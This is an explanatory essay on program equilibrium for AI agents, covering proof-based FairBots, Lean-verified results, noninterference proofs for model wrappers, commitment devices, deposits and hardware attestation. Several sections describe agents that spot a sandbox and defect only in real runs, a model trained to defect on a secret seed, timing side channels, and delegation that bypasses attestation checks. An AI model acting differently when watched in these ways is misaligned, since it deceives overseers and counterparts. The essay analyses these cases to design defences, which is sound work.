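Like its simulating namesake, the Löbian FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 3 when it could get 4. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this:

```
PrudentBot(counterpart):
    if PA proves that counterpart(PrudentBot) = Cooperate
    and PA+1 proves that counterpart(DefectBot) = Defect:
        return Cooperate
    otherwise:
        return Defect
```

CooperateBot cooperates even with DefectBot, so it fails the second check and PrudentBot defects against it. PrudentBot still cooperates with FairBot and with other PrudentBots.

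PA+1 is PA plus an axiom stating that PA is consistent. PrudentBot needs this axiom, for example, when it faces FairBot. FairBot defects against DefectBot because it finds no proof in PA that DefectBot cooperates. To prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, PrudentBot has to show that no such proof exists. But an inconsistent system proves everything, including that DefectBot cooperates, and PA can't prove its own consistency. With the extra axiom, the proof is easy. If PrudentBot used PA for both checks, it would defect against FairBot and against copies of itself.

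Barasz and colleagues show that the check involving DefectBot is necessary, because a program of this type that considers only how its counterpart treats it can't both cooperate with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot. But exploiting CooperateBot is risky, as Oesterheld described, because player 2 may sometimes submit a program that punishes anyone who does so.

### Machine-checked results

It is easy to make mistakes in arguments about programs that reason about each other. Duclaux and colleagues wrote their proofs in Lean, a language with a small core program, the kernel, that checks every step. The code is about 159,000 lines long and took about two months to produce. The researchers designed the definitions and the statements to prove, and AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code. Nobody has to trust the agents, because the kernel rejects any invalid proof.

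*Proving Your Way to Cooperation* describes a library of nine programs and an AI system that turns a strategy described in words into a theorem that Lean has checked. The programs form 45 pairings, counting each program against itself, and the system proved the outcomes of 40 of them again on its own.

Duclaux and colleagues also settled an open problem about what happens when FairBot meets CupodBot. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The swap turns each program's search into the other's, so the searches either both succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, FairBot would cooperate while CupodBot defected, which is impossible because no program can exploit FairBot. Both searches therefore fail, so FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

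They then let players choose among eight programs, including several that simulate their counterparts. The Löbian FairBot was the only program that appeared in every equilibrium with full cooperation, and both players chose it at least a ninth of the time in each one.

### What a sandbox detector does to a proof

Let e stand for everything a program can read from its surroundings, such as the time, replies from servers and stored memories. The earlier example of an agent that contacts a time server then looks like this:

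```
Detector(counterpart, e):
    if e contains a reply from the time server:
        return Defect
    otherwise:
        return Cooperate
```

FairBot has no access to the value e will take in the real run, so it must search for a proof that Detector(FairBot, e) = Cooperate for every possible e. That statement is false, since Detector defects whenever the server replies. A sound proof system can't prove a false statement, so FairBot finds no proof and defects. In the real run both players get 1.

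The detector's accuracy makes no difference, because a proof has to cover every value of e, including values that no sandbox could reproduce. A simulated run shows what a program does for only one value. A program that defects only when it sees a clue found in 1% of real runs and never in a sandbox would pass any number of simulated runs, but FairBot would still find no proof that it cooperates.

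The proof must cover every possible e. FairBot could easily prove that Detector cooperates when the network is disconnected, but that proof would give it no more information than a simulated run. FairBot itself never reads e, so the proof that two FairBots cooperate still holds.

The table compares the two FairBots when player 2 submits one of them, with ε = 0.05. Player 1's payoff comes first.

| Player 1's program | Against the ε-grounded FairBot | Against the Löbian FairBot |
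|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates, and FairBot can prove it | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Detects the sandbox perfectly | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Defects only on a clue found in 1% of real runs | 3.01, 2.97 | 0.01, 3.97 |
| Always cooperates, but FairBot can't prove it | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |

If the sandbox has a flaw that player 2 doesn't know about, simulation leads player 2 to trust a program that will defect. With proof, player 2 instead refuses to cooperate with any program whose behavior it can't prove. The last row shows that a missing proof first hurts an honest player 1. Player 1 could raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by submitting DefectBot, and then player 2 would also get 1.

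Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that if each player can always switch to a program that takes a different action but looks the same to the other player, then programs that don't choose at random can sustain only the equilibria of the ordinary game. If players can observe each other only through simulated runs, perfect sandbox detection gives them this ability, so the only possible outcome in the standard game is mutual defection. Access to the code removes this problem in principle, because any change to a program is visible, but the other player must still be able to work out what the change does.

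### Honest programs that FairBot can't prove

No method of proof can recognise every cooperative program. This follows from Rice's theorem, which states that no algorithm can decide whether any given program's behaviour has a particular property, unless all programs have that property or none do. For any program q, one can write a new program that runs q and then cooperates, so that it cooperates exactly when q stops. An algorithm that could always recognise cooperation could then tell whether any program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. A checker that always finishes and never trusts a defector must therefore reject some programs that cooperate.

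*In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* gives the example of ContrarianBot, a program that searches for a proof that its counterpart cooperates, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. When ContrarianBot plays itself, a proof that it cooperates would make it defect, so a sound proof system can't contain one. The search therefore fails and ContrarianBot cooperates, but its proof system can't prove that it does.

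In other cases a proof exists but may be too long. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that searches for a proof that its counterpart is CupodBot, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. Against FairBot this search fails, so the program cooperates. To prove that it will cooperate, FairBot has to prove, in at most k characters, that a search through all proofs of up to k characters fails. Whether such a proof fits within the limit depends on an open question in logic about how long proofs of consistency must be. If it doesn't fit, FairBot defects against a program that cooperates with it.

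Player 1 can often avoid the problems in these examples by choosing what to submit. Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but player 1 needs only one program that cooperates and is easy to prove things about. A short program with few branches is often enough. Finding such a program is harder if player 1 needs an agent whose skill comes from a large neural network.

### Proofs about neural networks

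A neural network is a fixed calculation, so in principle one can prove things about its output. A common method takes a range of inputs and works out, layer by layer, the range each number in the network could fall into. If every output in the final range is acceptable, the network is safe for all of those inputs.

These ranges are often too wide. Suppose a tiny network copies an input between 0 and 1 into two neurons, then calculates a score of 0.5 plus the first neuron minus the second. It cooperates if the score is above 0. The neurons cancel out, so the score is always 0.5 and the network always cooperates. But a method that treats the neurons separately uses only the fact that each lies between 0 and 1, so it calculates a range of −0.5 to 1.5 for the score and can't prove cooperation.

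Splitting the inputs into three equal ranges solves the problem. Within each range the neurons can differ by at most 1/3, so the score is at least 1/6. But with ten independent inputs, splitting each into three would give 3¹⁰, or 59,049, cases. Practical tools reduce this number by tracking how neurons depend on each other and splitting only where necessary. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs of 1,000 tokens.

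Researchers compare tools for verifying neural networks in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part, with 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. Proving that a language model agent cooperates in every environment is a much larger task. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) describes the opacity of language models as a fundamental challenge to certifying them, and proposes using formal language theory to work out what particular architectures can and can't do. Such results would not by themselves show what a particular trained model will do in a particular game.

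Oesterheld told Filan that he likes the proof-based approach but wonders which programs one can prove things about in practice. Both see it partly as a metaphor for agents that have good beliefs about each other, though perhaps not exact proofs. Levine mentions logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to statements not yet proved or disproved. An agent could use it to estimate how likely its counterpart is to cooperate. But the check could fail open again, because player 1 could search for a program that defects but is assigned a high probability of cooperating.

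### Proofs about ordinary software

Automated tools are better suited to ordinary code. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (2026) reports on the 15th competition for such tools, the largest comparison of them so far. Some tools can also analyse a program without its source code. *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* gives the example of Mayhem, which won a 2016 contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Mayhem uses symbolic execution, which replaces a program's inputs with unknowns and traces the paths the program could take. Symbolic execution of Detector would follow both branches, including the one a disconnected sandbox never triggers.

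AI systems that write proofs make this approach easier. Player 1 could have an AI write a program and a proof that the program cooperates, then send both to player 2. Player 2 would only have to check the proof, which is usually much easier than finding one, and would not have to trust player 1 or the AI. The Lean results show that AI can already do this kind of work for small programs in a simple language designed for the purpose, but not how well it would work for the software around a deployed agent.

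Better AI provers help honest players, because they can prove cooperation for more of the programs that do cooperate. They can never prove it for a program that defects in the real run, since no such proof exists.

### What a proof leaves out

A proof covers only the inputs that its model of the program includes. Suppose the model includes the clock and the network but not the time a calculation takes. If the sandbox runs more slowly than the real machine, a program could time its own work and defect only when it runs fast. A proof that treats the timing as fixed might still show that the program always cooperates, so the check would wrongly accept the program, as a simulation would. Proof protects against clues that nobody has thought of only if they reach the program through an input that the model includes.

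The tools must be correct too. The results of Duclaux and colleagues depend on the Lean kernel, an existing library of mathematical logic, and ten definitions they wrote themselves. A flawed definition could make a theorem true but irrelevant to the programs people run. *Axiom-Audited Trustworthy Formalization of Game-Theoretic Commitment in Lean* reduces this risk in another model of cooperation by isolating the model's single trust assumption, that a player's signed statement reflects what the player intends. This makes the assumption easy to find, but Lean can't check whether it holds in the world.

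The proof is about the code that player 1 supplied. Player 2 needs separate evidence, such as remote attestation, that this is the code player 1 is running.

### Proving that an agent ignores its surroundings

Player 2 only needs to prove that player 1's agent acts the same way in a sandbox as in the real run, and can then simulate the agent to see whether it cooperates. Computer security researchers call this kind of property noninterference, and introduced it in the 1980s to show that secret inputs can't affect what outsiders see. Here, e must not affect the agent's action.

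Let x be the inputs that are the same in both runs, such as the counterpart's program. The agent has noninterference if

agent(x, e) = agent(x, e′) for every x, e and e′.

An agent can satisfy this condition without cooperating, as DefectBot does. But if an agent satisfies it, a simulated run with any e shows what the agent will do in the real run.

The advantage is that player 2 may be able to prove this without understanding the neural network at all. Let M be a large language model, treated as a calculation that turns a text and a random seed into an answer. Player 1 puts it inside a short program called a wrapper:

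```
Wrapper(counterpart, seed, e):
    prompt = fixed instructions + text of counterpart
    answer = M(prompt, seed)
    if answer is "cooperate":
        return Cooperate
    otherwise:
        return Defect
```

The prompt doesn't contain e, so M receives the same prompt in both runs. If the seed is also the same, M gives the same answer, and the wrapper turns that answer into the same action. This proof doesn't depend on what M has learned, so it works even if player 1 trained M to recognise sandboxes.

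If the seeds differ, M may give different answers in the two runs, but it cooperates with the same probability c in both as long as the seeds come from the same distribution. The earlier formula for FairBot's counterpart, u₁ = 1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)c, then applies. With ε = 0.05, if M cooperates for 97% of seeds, both players get about 2.94. Player 1 would get the most by using a model that always cooperates.

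Now suppose the wrapper adds the current time to the prompt. The first step of the proof fails because the prompts may differ, and nobody can easily prove how M will respond to different prompts. Player 2 should refuse to cooperate even though M might ignore the time, so this check fails closed as well. If the task needs live information, such as a price, the players could fetch it once and supply the same value to both runs, which would make the price part of x instead of e.

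The seed for the real run must also come from a source that player 1 can't control or predict. If player 1 could choose it, player 1 could train M to defect only on one secret seed. Player 2's simulations would almost never use that seed, so M would pass them and then defect in the real run.

The proof also assumes that M always gives the same answer for the same prompt and seed. Different processors can round numbers slightly differently, which sometimes changes a model's answer. To rule this out, the players would have to specify the arithmetic exactly or use the same type of machine for both runs.

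Player 2's program could combine the two methods by first requiring a proof of noninterference and then acting as an ε-grounded FairBot. If both players submit such a program, neither program's action depends on e, and a checker can establish this by tracing where e goes in the code. The programs don't need Löb's theorem, because neither has to prove that the other cooperates.

### When one player proves and the other simulates

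The players don't have to agree on a method. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, Oesterheld proves that a Löbian FairBot and an ε-grounded FairBot cooperate with each other. The argument again uses Löb's theorem:

1. If there is a proof that the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates, the Löbian FairBot finds it and cooperates.
2. If the Löbian FairBot cooperates, so does the ε-grounded FairBot, because it either cooperates outright or copies its counterpart.
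3. So if there is a proof that the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates, it does cooperate.
4. By Löb's theorem, there is such a proof, so both programs cooperate.

PrudentBot can't prove that the ε-grounded FairBot always defects against DefectBot, because it sometimes cooperates. Oesterheld therefore changes PrudentBot slightly, so that it requires a proof that its counterpart defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. This version cooperates with the ε-grounded FairBot if θ is at most 1 − ε (0.95 when ε = 0.05). If θ is higher, it defects, and the ε-grounded FairBot almost always does too.

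The note also covers a program that cooperates if it can prove "if this program cooperates, so does its counterpart". Any two of these four programs cooperate with each other and are in equilibrium if 0 < ε ≤ 2/3 and θ ≤ 1 − ε. CliqueBot cooperates with none of them.

A program can use a proof when there is one and simulate otherwise, an approach Filan found intuitively appealing. This would save time against simple programs and still allow cooperation with opaque ones, but it is safe only if the program also requires a proof of noninterference before it simulates, and defects if it can't find one. Without that requirement, a sandbox detector exploits the program just as it would exploit an ordinary ε-grounded FairBot, because the search for a proof fails and the program falls back on simulation.

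## Binding commitments and common executors

Player 2 can use a proof or a simulated run to learn what player 1's program will do, but this helps only if the program decides player 1's action. In the formal program game it does by definition, because players can't withdraw a program after submitting it. Outside that game, the owner of an AI agent can usually stop it, edit it or act in its place, so something else has to make the submitted program binding.

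### When the owner can override the program

Suppose both players submit a Löbian FairBot, and each program finds its proof and chooses to cooperate. Player 1 then presses a button that changes its own action to defection. Player 2's program has already chosen, so player 1 gets 4 and player 2 gets 0. If player 2 has a button too, both are back in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, and each presses its own.

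For player 2, the button is as bad as perfect sandbox detection and harder to guard against. Player 1's program cooperates in every simulated run, and a proof that it cooperates in every environment is correct, because the decision to defect happens outside the program. Swapping the program after the other player has inspected it has the same effect. *Conditional Recall* (2025) lists such changes among the practical problems of program equilibrium.

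A button that often fails does less harm. If it works with probability r, player 2 gets 3(1 − r) on average by submitting FairBot. Player 2 would get 1 by submitting DefectBot, because player 1's FairBot would defect in return. So player 2 still does better by cooperating if r is below 2/3.

### The donation example

A common executor is a party or machine that all the players trust to run their programs and carry out the outputs, so no player can override its own program. In the donation example from Kovarik and colleagues, Cecile does this for Alice and Bob, who can each give a charity up to $100,000 but would each rather the other paid.

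Suppose Alice and Bob each value every dollar the charity receives at 60 cents, whoever gives it. They then face another Prisoner's Dilemma. If both give $100,000, each gains $20,000. If only Bob gives, Alice gains $60,000 and Bob loses $40,000. If neither gives, neither gains anything.

Cecile puts the two programs through a recursive joint simulation, in which each reads a list of the donations made in the runs below it. Suppose both programs give $100,000 unless the list contains a smaller donation, and that Cecile's computer happens to stop after two levels of simulation:

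1. The innermost programs receive an empty list and return $100,000 each.
2. The programs one level up receive a list with one pair of donations and return the same amounts.
3. The real programs receive a list with two pairs of donations and again return $100,000 each. Cecile sends the money.

The real and simulated programs receive lists of different lengths but, as in any recursive joint simulation, a program can't tell from the length of its list whether it is real. Cecile's computer also gives it no clock, network or memory that it could use to find out.

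Cecile has to simulate often enough for this uncertainty to matter. If Alice's program returns nothing after seeing a clean list, Alice gains an extra $40,000 if the run is real. If it is a simulation, the real programs see the refusal and give nothing, so Alice loses $20,000. With simulation probability p, refusing doesn't pay if

(1 − p) × 40,000 ≤ p × 20,000,

so p must be at least 2/3, or an average of two simulations for each real run.

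### Live accounts and trust in Cecile

If the agents have to pay from Alice's and Bob's own bank accounts, Cecile must imitate the banks too, and a single transaction could expose the fake. For example, Alice's agent could send one cent to an outside account and ask the account's owner whether the money arrived. If the agent can also browse the web, Cecile must also fake any page it might open.

Live accounts also weaken the commitment, because Alice still has her password and can empty the account before the agent pays. Alice and Bob can reduce both problems by transferring the money to Cecile in advance and having her supply any outside information as a fixed input to every run. The agents then need no access to the banks. This wouldn't work for an agent whose job is to act on the web.

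The arrangement also moves the problem of trust to Cecile, who could keep the money, run a different program or show Bob's program to Alice. *Conditional Recall* cites Akbarpour and Li's result that many standard auction rules become unworkable if a self-interested auctioneer can exploit the information it sees. The auctioneer then needs its own commitment device.

A smart contract can do part of Cecile's job. It is a program that can hold money and pay it out by fixed rules, and it runs on a blockchain, a network of computers that all run the same code and agree on the result. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) suggests that smart contracts could carry out transactions that depend on other parties' contracts. Lin and colleagues note that such decentralised cryptographic mechanisms bring their own security risks.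 A smart contract can also typically read the current block number, so programs that run on a blockchain may have a clock, which they would not have had on Cecile's computer.

### Promises that depend on other promises

If player 1 makes an unbreakable promise to cooperate in the standard game, player 2 defects and gets 4. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) makes the general point that no unilateral commitment leads to mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

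Promising money doesn't solve this. Player 1 could promise to pay player 2 slightly more than 1 for cooperating. Player 2 would then cooperate, but player 1 would still defect and end up with almost 3, while player 2 would get barely more than 1. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of cooperation between language model agents, cites a 2005 result by Jackson and Wilkie that unilateral commitments to side payments do not achieve cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

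A useful commitment therefore has to depend on what the other player commits to, and such commitments are easy to get wrong. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) describes two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if both players commit to matching the other's action, mutual cooperation and mutual defection each satisfy both commitments. If one player commits to matching and the other to doing the opposite, no pair of actions satisfies both.

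Kalai and colleagues avoid these contradictions by letting a commitment depend on the other player's commitment rather than on the action it produces. For example, a shop can promise to match the price printed in its competitor's advertisement, because that price is fixed before anyone applies the matching rules.

Their main example is a divorce in which each spouse may hire a lawyer. A tough lawyer is always aggressive. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. A spouse can also go without a lawyer and simply choose an action. With the payoffs of the standard game, player 1 gets:

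| Player 1 | Player 2 hires a flexible lawyer | Player 2 hires a tough lawyer | Player 2 cooperates without a lawyer | Player 2 is aggressive without a lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hires a flexible lawyer** | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| **Hires a tough lawyer** | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| **Cooperates without a lawyer** | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **Is aggressive without a lawyer** | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

The flexible lawyer is at least as good as every alternative in every column, so player 1 can hire one without predicting what player 2 will do. Nobody has to simulate a lawyer, because each lawyer recognises the other's type. The difficulty is then recognising types correctly, since a tough lawyer has an incentive to pass as a flexible one.

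### A lottery that neither player can rig

The commitment folk theorem extends this to every two-player game with finitely many actions. Kalai and colleagues construct a set of commitment devices whose equilibria cover all feasible, individually rational payoffs, and each player can still choose to play without committing. The set of payoffs is larger than in Tennenholtz's theorem because the players can randomise together.

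Suppose two players want the same item and each can fight for it or give it up. If both fight, they get 2 each. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both give up, they get 0. If they randomise independently, each fighting with the same probability, they average at most 3.125 each, because they sometimes both fight or both give up. If they tossed a coin for the item instead, they would average 5 each.

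The players can toss the coin themselves, without a referee. Each player submits a contract and a sealed number, 1 or 2. The contract gives the item to player 1 if the numbers match and to player 2 if they don't. As long as one player picks at random, the other can't change the odds. If the contracts differ, both players fight. Cryptography can replace the seal. Each player encodes their choice in a large number that is the product of either two or three primes and publishes it. The other player can't tell whether it has two or three prime factors until they are revealed.

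### Laws that refer to each other

Real laws contain similar conditions. Pennsylvania exempts nonresidents who work there from its income tax if their home state has a "reciprocal" agreement. In an early version of *Definable and Contractible Contracts*, Peters and Szentes (2009) ask what "reciprocal" has to mean. If the other state exempted Pennsylvanians unconditionally, Pennsylvania would have no reason to exempt that state's residents in return. The other state therefore needs a law that exempts only residents of states with a law like its own, which makes the definition circular.

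Peters and Szentes resolve the circle by giving every possible text a code number, so that contracts can refer to each other by number. They start with a template that contains a blank, x:

*Cooperate if the other contract is what you get by taking text number x and writing x in its blank. Otherwise defect.*

Let t be the template's own number. Writing t in the blank produces a contract that cooperates only with the text you get by writing t in the blank of text number t. Since text number t is the template, that text is the contract itself. Two players who sign it both cooperate, and a player who signs anything else triggers defection. The contract is a legal version of CliqueBot and is equally sensitive to wording, so even a contract with the same meaning in different words triggers defection.

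The published version, Peters and Szentes (2012), proves a folk theorem for these contracts when the players know all the relevant facts about each other. When players have private information, the contracts can support fewer outcomes than a central designer could. A common executor that collects everyone's information can therefore sometimes support outcomes that contracts between the players alone cannot.

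### Revealing secrets on condition

An AI agent that shares its code may also reveal private information, such as the highest price it would pay. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) let players make disclosure conditional. In their example, country 1 offers country 2 a share of a disputed territory, and the two countries go to war if country 2 refuses.

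Suppose the territory is worth 1 and war costs each country 0.1. Country 2 wins with probability 0.8 if its army is strong and 0.4 if it is weak. Only country 2 knows how strong its army is. If country 1 thinks a strong army is unlikely, it offers 0.3, which is what a weak country 2 could expect from war. A strong country 2 expects 0.7 from fighting, so it refuses. The war leaves country 1 with 0.1 on average.

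Country 2 could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also find a weak point that country 1 could attack. So country 2 commits to admitting them only if country 1 commits to offering 0.8 and not attacking the weak point. Country 2 then gets 0.8 instead of 0.7, and country 1 gets 0.2 instead of 0.1.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that with such commitments, players can reach any efficient outcome that gives each of them at least what they could secure alone. An outcome is efficient if no other would make one player better off without making another worse off. In the simplest version, each device checks that the others are the exact devices it expects. A more flexible version relies on simulation and must hide from each program how deep in the chain it is, so this version shares FairBot's weakness.

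DiGiovanni and Clifton also propose putting copies of the agents in a sealed box where they can read each other's full code. The copies report only what the agents' commitments require, and the box deletes its contents if a copy tries to send out a secret that another agent has refused to disclose. This protects the secrets, but it doesn't force the original agents to do what the copies reported. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that it is hard to show a counterpart that the shared code governs the agent's behaviour.

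### Deposits

A deposit works without anybody reading or controlling the agent's code. Each player gives a sum B to a third party before the game and loses it with probability q after defecting. In the standard game, a player gains 1 by defecting whatever the other player does, so with the deposit, defecting brings no net gain on average if qB is at least 1.

| Chance that a defection costs the player the deposit | Smallest deposit that deters defection |
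|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| 25% | 4 |
| 1% | 100 |

Sandbox detection makes no difference here, because the penalty depends on what the agent did in the real run. An agent that cooperates in every test and defects only when it sees a clue that appears in 1% of real runs still expects to lose at least 1 for every 1 it gains by defecting. Evidence from the real run, like the road measurements in the Volkswagen case, can then cost the defector money even in a game played once, as long as the evidence arrives before the third party returns the money.

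The judge may also punish honest players by mistake. If a cooperating player loses the deposit with probability g, the condition for deterring defection becomes (q − g)B ≥ 1. An honest player now expects to lose gB, and joins only if 3 − gB is at least 1, the payoff without any agreement. The smallest deposit that deters defection also meets this second condition if g is at most two-thirds of q, so even a judge who is often wrong can support cooperation. This assumes that the other player doesn't receive the lost deposit, since receiving it would give that player a reason to make false accusations.

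Hidden acts are a bigger problem. If reviewers eventually find one in 50 of the vulnerabilities the coding assistant might insert, the deposit must be 50 times what a single vulnerability is worth to the assistant's owner. The owner can also lose a deposit only once, so if the evidence arrives after 10,000 uses, the deposit has to exceed the total gain from defecting in all of them.

The deposit must also be large when the temptation is large. In the trust game from Kovařík and colleagues, Bobble gains $125,000 more by stealing Alice's savings than by managing them honestly. Even if Alice is certain to discover a theft, Bobble must deposit that much, which is more than the savings it asks her to hand over. At 5% interest, locking up the deposit for a year would cost Bobble $6,250, a quarter of its share of the profit.

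A deposit large enough to deter defection may be too small to compensate the victim, because deterrence depends on what the defector gains and compensation depends on what the victim loses. A $200 deposit may deter an agent's owner from skipping a backup to save $100. If the agent skips it anyway and destroys data worth millions, the deposit covers almost none of the damage.

A smart contract can hold deposits, but it can use only information that somebody records on the blockchain. It can confirm that a payment arrived by a deadline, but both players have to trust an outside judge to decide whether a piece of code is secure.

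### Extortion by the first to commit

The ability to commit also helps players who want more than a fair share. Suppose player 1 publishes a binding program before player 2 has chosen one. The program cooperates with probability 0.4 if player 2's program always cooperates, and always defects if it doesn't. If player 2 gives in, player 2 gets 1.2 on average and player 1 gets 3.6. If player 2 refuses, player 2 gets 1.

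A player can gain this kind of power simply by being readable. Kovařík and colleagues give the following game, with player 1's payoff listed first:

| | Player 2 plays left | Player 2 plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Player 1 plays down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Left is better for player 2 in both rows, so player 1 normally expects left, plays down and gets 2. If player 1 can simulate player 2's program for free before choosing, player 2 can submit a program that always plays right. Player 1 sees this and does best by playing up, but gets only 1, while player 2's payoff rises from 1 to 2. Player 1 would be better off without the ability to simulate.

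Kovarik and colleagues predict that players will join a joint simulation only when they expect to gain. If the same holds here, nobody has to accept less than 1 in the standard game, but player 2 would still accept 1.2. A common executor protects players better if it accepts sealed programs and opens them together. Player 2 then can't see player 1's demand in time to give in to it, so committing early brings no advantage.

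### When commitments clash

Sealed programs create a different risk, because both players may make demands. If both submit the program that cooperates with probability 0.4 only if the other is certain to cooperate, neither program meets the other's condition, and both players get a payoff of 1.

DiGiovanni and colleagues illustrate this with two AI assistants arranging a meeting between their owners, who meet only if both assistants choose the same time slot. Slot 1 is worth 3 to owner 1 and 1 to owner 2, slot 2 is worth 1 and 3, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. Each owner believes the other's program will probably yield to a firm demand, so each submits a program that always demands its owner's favourite slot. The assistants choose different slots, and both owners get 0.

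The proposed remedy is a program that can renegotiate. It contains a default program and a rule for replacing bad outcomes with better ones. It first computes the outcome of the two players' defaults playing each other. If that outcome is inefficient and both players' rules lead to the same improvement, the programs carry out the improvement. Otherwise they play their defaults. In the meeting example, both rules could replace a clash with slot 3, so each owner would get 1 instead of 0.

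Offering to renegotiate need not weaken an owner's demand, because the default stays as tough as before and the offer takes effect only when it makes neither player worse off. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions about what the players believe, each player is willing to renegotiate at least up to the lowest payoff that player could get in any efficient outcome, which is 1 in the meeting example. They also show that no higher payoff can be guaranteed in general.

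One assumption is that nobody punishes a program for being willing to renegotiate. The programs must also be able to tell from each other's code that they renegotiate. This is easy with a shared template but hard if the commitment is somewhere in a neural network's weights. DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that independently trained agents could understand each other's commitments unless their developers coordinated.

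### Choosing among the possible bargains

Many of the bargains that the folk theorems allow are unfair. In a preliminary draft, *Commitment Design*, Xiong (2018) proves that a suitably designed commitment protocol can always achieve an efficient outcome. But efficient outcomes can also be unfair, such as the one in the standard game that gives one player 1 and the other 3.67. Kalai and colleagues suggest offering players a restricted set of devices that can produce only fair outcomes, but this leaves open who would choose the set.

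In *CoopEval*, each language model proposes a contract, or a mediator whose full plan of action is public in advance. The models then vote for all the proposals they approve of, and the benchmark breaks ties at random.

Kalai and colleagues compare the choice to an estate agent's office with a large stock of contracts, where a sale goes through only if buyer and seller sign the same one. The two would hardly ever pick the same contract without talking first. If they can talk, they will probably agree on one, even though nothing they say is binding until they sign.

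## Hardware attestation and cryptographic proof of execution

Whatever bargain two players sign, each needs evidence that the other is running the program it published. This evidence can be a signed report from the processor that runs the program or a cryptographic proof that a particular model produced a particular answer.

### How remote attestation works

Many server processors can set aside memory that the rest of the machine can't read or alter. The usual name for this is a trusted execution environment. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the hardware encrypts this memory with keys that the machine's operating system never has. Suppose player 1 runs FairBot there and player 2 wants to check:

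1. Player 1's machine loads FairBot into the protected memory.
2. The processor computes a hash of what it has loaded. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the code does.
3. Player 2 picks a fresh random number, called a nonce, and sends it to player 1's machine.
4. The processor signs a report containing the hash and the nonce. The signing key is meant never to leave the hardware, and a certificate from the manufacturer confirms that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
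5. Player 2 checks the signature, the certificate and the nonce, and compares the hash with that of the published program.

Without the nonce, player 1 could run FairBot once, keep the report, switch to DefectBot and send the old report whenever anyone asked.

Comparing hashes is as literal as CliqueBot's comparison of texts, but player 1's program has to match only what player 1 published. The two players can therefore still use quite different programs.

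### Adding the GPU

Large models run on GPUs, so a report on the CPU alone leaves out most of the computation. In NVIDIA's confidential computing mode, the GPU starts in a protected state and encrypts its connection to the CPU. The verifier checks a report from each chip, and the GPU releases its session keys only after both pass.

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists what a verifier learns about the GPU, including the driver and firmware versions, whether the nonce matches and whether the measurements match the reference values. NVIDIA runs separate services that verify reports, supply the reference values and handle certificate status.

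Intel recommends checking the processor and GPU together, because the processor establishes trust in the GPU and manages the data that flows to it. If only the GPU were checked, it could be genuine but still receive any data the owner chose, through unprotected software.

The protection also depends on the chip's generation. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that NVIDIA's H100 doesn't encrypt its high-speed memory or the direct links between GPUs, so when a model is split across several GPUs, data moving between them has to go through the host. The newer Blackwell generation encrypts both. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), an outside security analysis, found that NVIDIA leaves many technical details undefined and keeps most of the components closed. A player who trusts such a GPU therefore relies heavily on NVIDIA's own account of it.

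### What a valid report shows

A valid report shows that a particular piece of code was loaded on a particular kind of chip, but not what the code will do. Suppose player 1 publishes Detector, the program that defects when a time server replies, and then runs it unmodified. The hash matches and the report is valid, but Detector still cooperates in a disconnected sandbox and defects in the real run.

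Attestation makes other evidence more useful. If player 2 has simulated a program or proved something about it, a valid attestation report shows that player 1 is running that program. Player 2 must still account for the program's ability to detect a sandbox in the simulation or proof.

The basic report also leaves out anything that reaches the program after launch. Player 1 could start an approved model and then send it a message telling it to defect. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes Omega, a system that covers more of this. The user sends a request with a policy and a nonce. After the agent finishes, Omega measures the input, the policy and the result, and combines these measurements with its earlier ones of the model and other components. The user gets the report together with the result, so player 2 could see what the agent had received, but only after the agent had chosen.

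Attestation doesn't stop player 1 from overriding the program either. To prevent this, the action has to require a key that exists only in the protected memory. For example, a bank account might pay out only on orders that FairBot has signed with that key. Player 1 could still switch the machine off, so player 2 should treat a missing answer as a defection.

### Attested agents

*When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of this kind of hardware protection for AI agents, describes how Omega's agents check each other. Each agent includes a fingerprint of its full software configuration in its messages, and its peers verify the fingerprint before they let it join a shared task. *AI Identity* (2026) describes a protocol, CrossGuard, in which protected environments on Intel and AMD processors verify each other, so agents don't need to run on the same brand of chip.

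Delegation can bypass these checks. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a design that compares an agent's model, tools and system prompt with approved versions just before it runs, and refuses to start it if anything differs. But the design doesn't repeat the check for agents that the request reaches later, so an approved agent could pass the decision to an unapproved one. The prototype runs its checks inside a single simulated process, without signed hardware reports.

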